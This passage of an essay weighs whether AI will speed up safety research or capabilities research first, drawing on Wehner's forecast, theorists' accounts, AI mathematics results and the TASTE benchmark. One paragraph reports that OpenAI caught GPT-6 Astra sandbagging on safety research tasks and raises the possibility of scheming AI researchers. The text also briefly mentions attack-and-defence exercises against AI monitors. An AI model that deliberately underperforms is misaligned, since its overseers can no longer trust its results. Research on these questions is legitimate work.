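The capabilities fields average 6.45 and the safety fields 5.21, so Wehner expects most capabilities research to speed up tenfold before most safety research. Pre-training is the exception because it needs so much computing power that extra labour does little to speed it up.

Nearly all of the gap comes from feedback quality. Without that factor, capabilities research would average 6.02 and safety research 5.94. Capabilities research would still do better on most of the other factors, but safety research's smaller need for computing power would almost offset this. Wehner therefore wants safety researchers to turn more of their problems into scored tasks, for instance by building simulated environments in which one team attacks a monitor and another defends it. That would raise safety research's rating, but a field with bad measures could also speed up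 in the wrong direction.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers not to rely on it heavily. The result is sensitive to the weights, which Wehner is quite unsure of. Better AI might also speed up every field at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter. The calculation leaves out how well work divides among many agents, where people slow it down, and whether researchers will move from one field to another.

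One reader also pointed out that the AI doing the research may not be scheming, so it would make sense to forecast the two cases separately. Leaving scheming out narrows the gap only from 1.24 to 0.94, but the worry has some basis, since OpenAI has caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks.

The same reader expected feedback on capabilities to get slower. Once an AI does well at most tasks that take a week, it may take a week of testing to find out whether a change has improved it. Many safety tests will still work with tasks lasting minutes or hours. The slowdown doesn't apply to research on efficiency, where the model's abilities stay the same, or to pre-training, which already has a quick measure of progress. For the other capabilities fields it is the most serious objection, because the speed of feedback decides which work gains.

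Another reader thought some fields can use large amounts of mediocre work. Mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are worth little, but a researcher in AI control can learn a lot from thousands of attacks that would fool only an amateur. Wehner agreed that this was another factor but didn't think it changed the conclusion. A third reader doubted that capabilities research needs as little creativity as the ratings imply, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new idea. Wehner accepted that the forecast becomes much less relevant if the next big advance is a new idea like the transformer.

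So far, agents' results haven't matched the forecast's order very closely. Agents did very well at weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in scalable oversight, which is ninth in the forecast, and badly at Epoch AI's capabilities problem, even though it had a clear score. The forecast's seven factors don't include how much room for improvement earlier researchers had left. Safety research is a younger field than capabilities research, so it may have more easy gains left, at least for a while.

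### What theorists say AI does for them

Alignment theory is last on Wehner's list, and its researchers disagree about how much AI helps them. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell found AI almost useless for new theory and called it "Google Search Plus Plus".

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives a more positive account. Paul Christiano returned that summer to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. Its researchers use AI extensively, and he was looking for someone to lead the automation of their technical work.

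The two accounts may differ because ARC has a fairly precise idea of what counts as success. For example, an explanation of a chess program should let you predict how often the program will win from a given position, using less computing power than playing the games would take. An agent can test an explanation by checking how well it predicts. A theorist who is still looking for the right definition of a concept can't give an agent a test like that.

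Christiano thinks AI may speed up everything else while its conceptual research remains "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. Even if the research is good, people may not understand it quickly enough to trust it. Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and wants people to think about alternatives now instead of leaving it all to future AI. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

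How much AI helps can also change within a single project. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes an interpretability project that looked for ways to break a network's parameters down into meaningful parts. For months, the team ran batches of experiments on toy models, looked at the results, adjusted the method and started again. One researcher on the team estimated that better software around existing models could make this cycle three to five times faster. Many agents would each do a few rounds, while people read a selection of the results and decided what to explore next.

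Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5–2 times. The team had switched from toy models to real ones, so experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three. The measures had also become less clear, and the team had to think harder about which versions were worth trying. Estimates made early in a project, when experiments are quick and measures are clear, can therefore be much too high for later work.

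### Proofs that people can't read

AI's rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 provides a check on these accounts. In March, Africa expected AI to automate well-defined mathematical work six to 12 months later than machine learning experiments, but mathematics moved faster. De Toffoli and Duede list some of the results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

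Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, still thought in September that all AI mathematics so far was "conceptually stale", meaning that AI had built extremely difficult constructions from known pieces by known methods. Ruthenis found it telling that AI had solved Navier–Stokes before it produced even a small new concept. One reader agreed, and added that experts can usually follow an AI's proof straight away, whereas mathematicians must slowly build new knowledge to understand the best human work.

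Human mathematicians had done some of the earlier work. By 2023, according to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the related Euler equations can break down. Their technique combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into a new one.

But "conceptually stale" was already too strong. A month earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on how prime numbers are distributed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Mathematicians disagreed about the Erdős result. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in The Decoder, thought it showed that AI can have "original ingenious ideas", while Bloom saw nothing fundamentally new in its geometry.

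The Riemann proof is harder to judge because people can't read it yet. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, but Alpöge didn't publish an explanation in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one would run to about 60,000 pages. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the surprising move with which the program AlphaGo beat a champion Go player. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof ought to give people insight, and that this one doesn't.

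An unreadable proof might be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a system has a certain property, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know why the system has it so they can design the next one.

These results still change what theorists can do. Someone who can state a theorem precisely may no longer have to prove it themselves, which also makes definitions faster to test. Suppose a theorist proposes a definition of an AI that never resists being switched off. An AI agent could try to prove that only an AI that does nothing fits the definition. If it succeeds, the theorist can drop the definition that afternoon instead of after a month's work.

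The theorist must still judge whether a definition captures the original worry. Africa's example is a chatbot's "persona", which might be a state the model keeps returning to, a hidden variable, or a cluster in its activations. AI could prove theorems about all three without showing which one matters for safety. So nothing AI has proved contradicts the theorists' complaints about new concepts, although the result on primes suggests the complaints may not hold for much longer.

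### Measuring research ability

AI companies have benchmarks for research that makes AI more capable, and they can train models to do well on them. frmsaul wants the same for safety research, and in November 2026 suggested *AISafetyResearchBench*, which had no tasks or scores at the time and is so far only a proposed name.

The tasks could include puzzles that involve inspecting a network's internal workings. At least two small companies already specialise in making tasks for safety research. People would still have to choose measures, build threat models and interpret surprising results.

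Baig, Joren and Benton tried to measure some of the judgement this requires in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

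Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance. The best of 19 models with independent preferences unrelated to the researchers' would typically score about 60% on 92 pairs, so Fable 5's result could be luck. It probably has some real skill, though, because it scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, and it also improved with more reasoning when it had to score proposals one at a time.

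The models made some simple mistakes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured the proposal that best answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. On 18 pairs written for the same question, they did 17 points better when the question was hidden.

People weren't very reliable either. Baig and colleagues compared all the researchers' first judgements and found that they agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs didn't raise that figure, but it did raise agreement on the judgements researchers were strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. *TASTE* also measures only whether a model agrees with experts, so a model could get a perfect score and share all their blind spots. A better test would be to carry out some of the proposals and see which ones people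 learned from, though that would take far longer.

### What researchers do instead

As agents take over the experiments, researchers' work shifts towards the judgements that *TASTE* tries to measure. In a project on sycophancy, a researcher would no longer write the training code but would still choose what to measure, try to explain surprises such as the rising exam scores, and decide what the agents should do next.

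Africa wants to concentrate on turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which matter, while building tools to take over the more clearly specified work. Africa also recommends looking for people who have thought hard about how groups work together, since managing many agents may require similar skills. The interpretability researcher expects agents' ideas to be useful even when most are wrong, because one might point a good researcher to the underlying problem.

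Hobbhahn and Wehner would both like researchers to write detailed proposals for agents to carry out. Wehner would also like researchers to publish failed experiments and transcripts of their discussions, because AI has less public material to learn from in safety research than in capabilities research.

It is less clear how new researchers will learn to make these judgements. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, written by theory researchers, explains that doctoral students traditionally learn which approaches are promising, and when they are being misled, by spending years working through technical arguments. Students can now hand that work to AI. The same researchers found that AI could quickly write a lot of complex code, then get stuck for hours on something trivial, such as printing which round of a loop was running. A student who had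 never written such code might not realise that anything was wrong.

A team that hires only people with good judgement relies on somebody else to train them. A team could instead train beginners by letting them do some projects by hand, even when an agent would be faster, and by asking them to predict the result of each experiment before the agents finish it. Making these predictions would take little time and would give beginners far more practice than running every experiment themselves.

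### Who gets the best models first

AI companies can use their best models before anyone else. The public couldn't use the version of Claude that impressed Maynard. Christiano's automation lead will have to build tools and also secure access to models and computing power for ARC.

Early access may matter less to an outside group that already has a good question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also proved one of the ten results after OpenAI announced them and people knew what to ask. He concludes that asking the right question is often the only barrier. This example probably makes the public models look better than they are, because knowing that a problem can be solved helps a great deal.

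Safety research also depends less on computing power than capabilities research does, if Wehner's ratings are right. Anthropic's five-day run on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000, which many outside groups could afford. But they couldn't have repeated the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic had the early version. Outside groups can therefore do a lot with small open models, measures and threat models, but they need a company's help to find out whether a fix works on the models that company sells.

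Wehner suggests that companies spend a month using each new model only for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. They could also promise a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research, as OpenAI did in 2023. Wehner would also like developers to prioritize the abilities that help safety most, such as forecasting and threat modelling, which is close to what Demski wanted.

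Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months and its computing power stays constant. Using all of that power for safety research in the first month would provide the same total as using about 17% of it for the whole six months. The month of full use is better for work that has to happen before the model helps build its successor, such as testing it or preparing a monitor. The steady share is better for research in which each experiment depends on the last, and it gives people more time to check what the agents produce.

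A month of early access helps little if the safety team spends most of it adapting its software, or if the model does worse on safety tasks than it could. A company would also find this promise hard to keep while its rivals use their new models for capabilities research from the first day. Neither promise would help outside groups unless the company let them use the model too.
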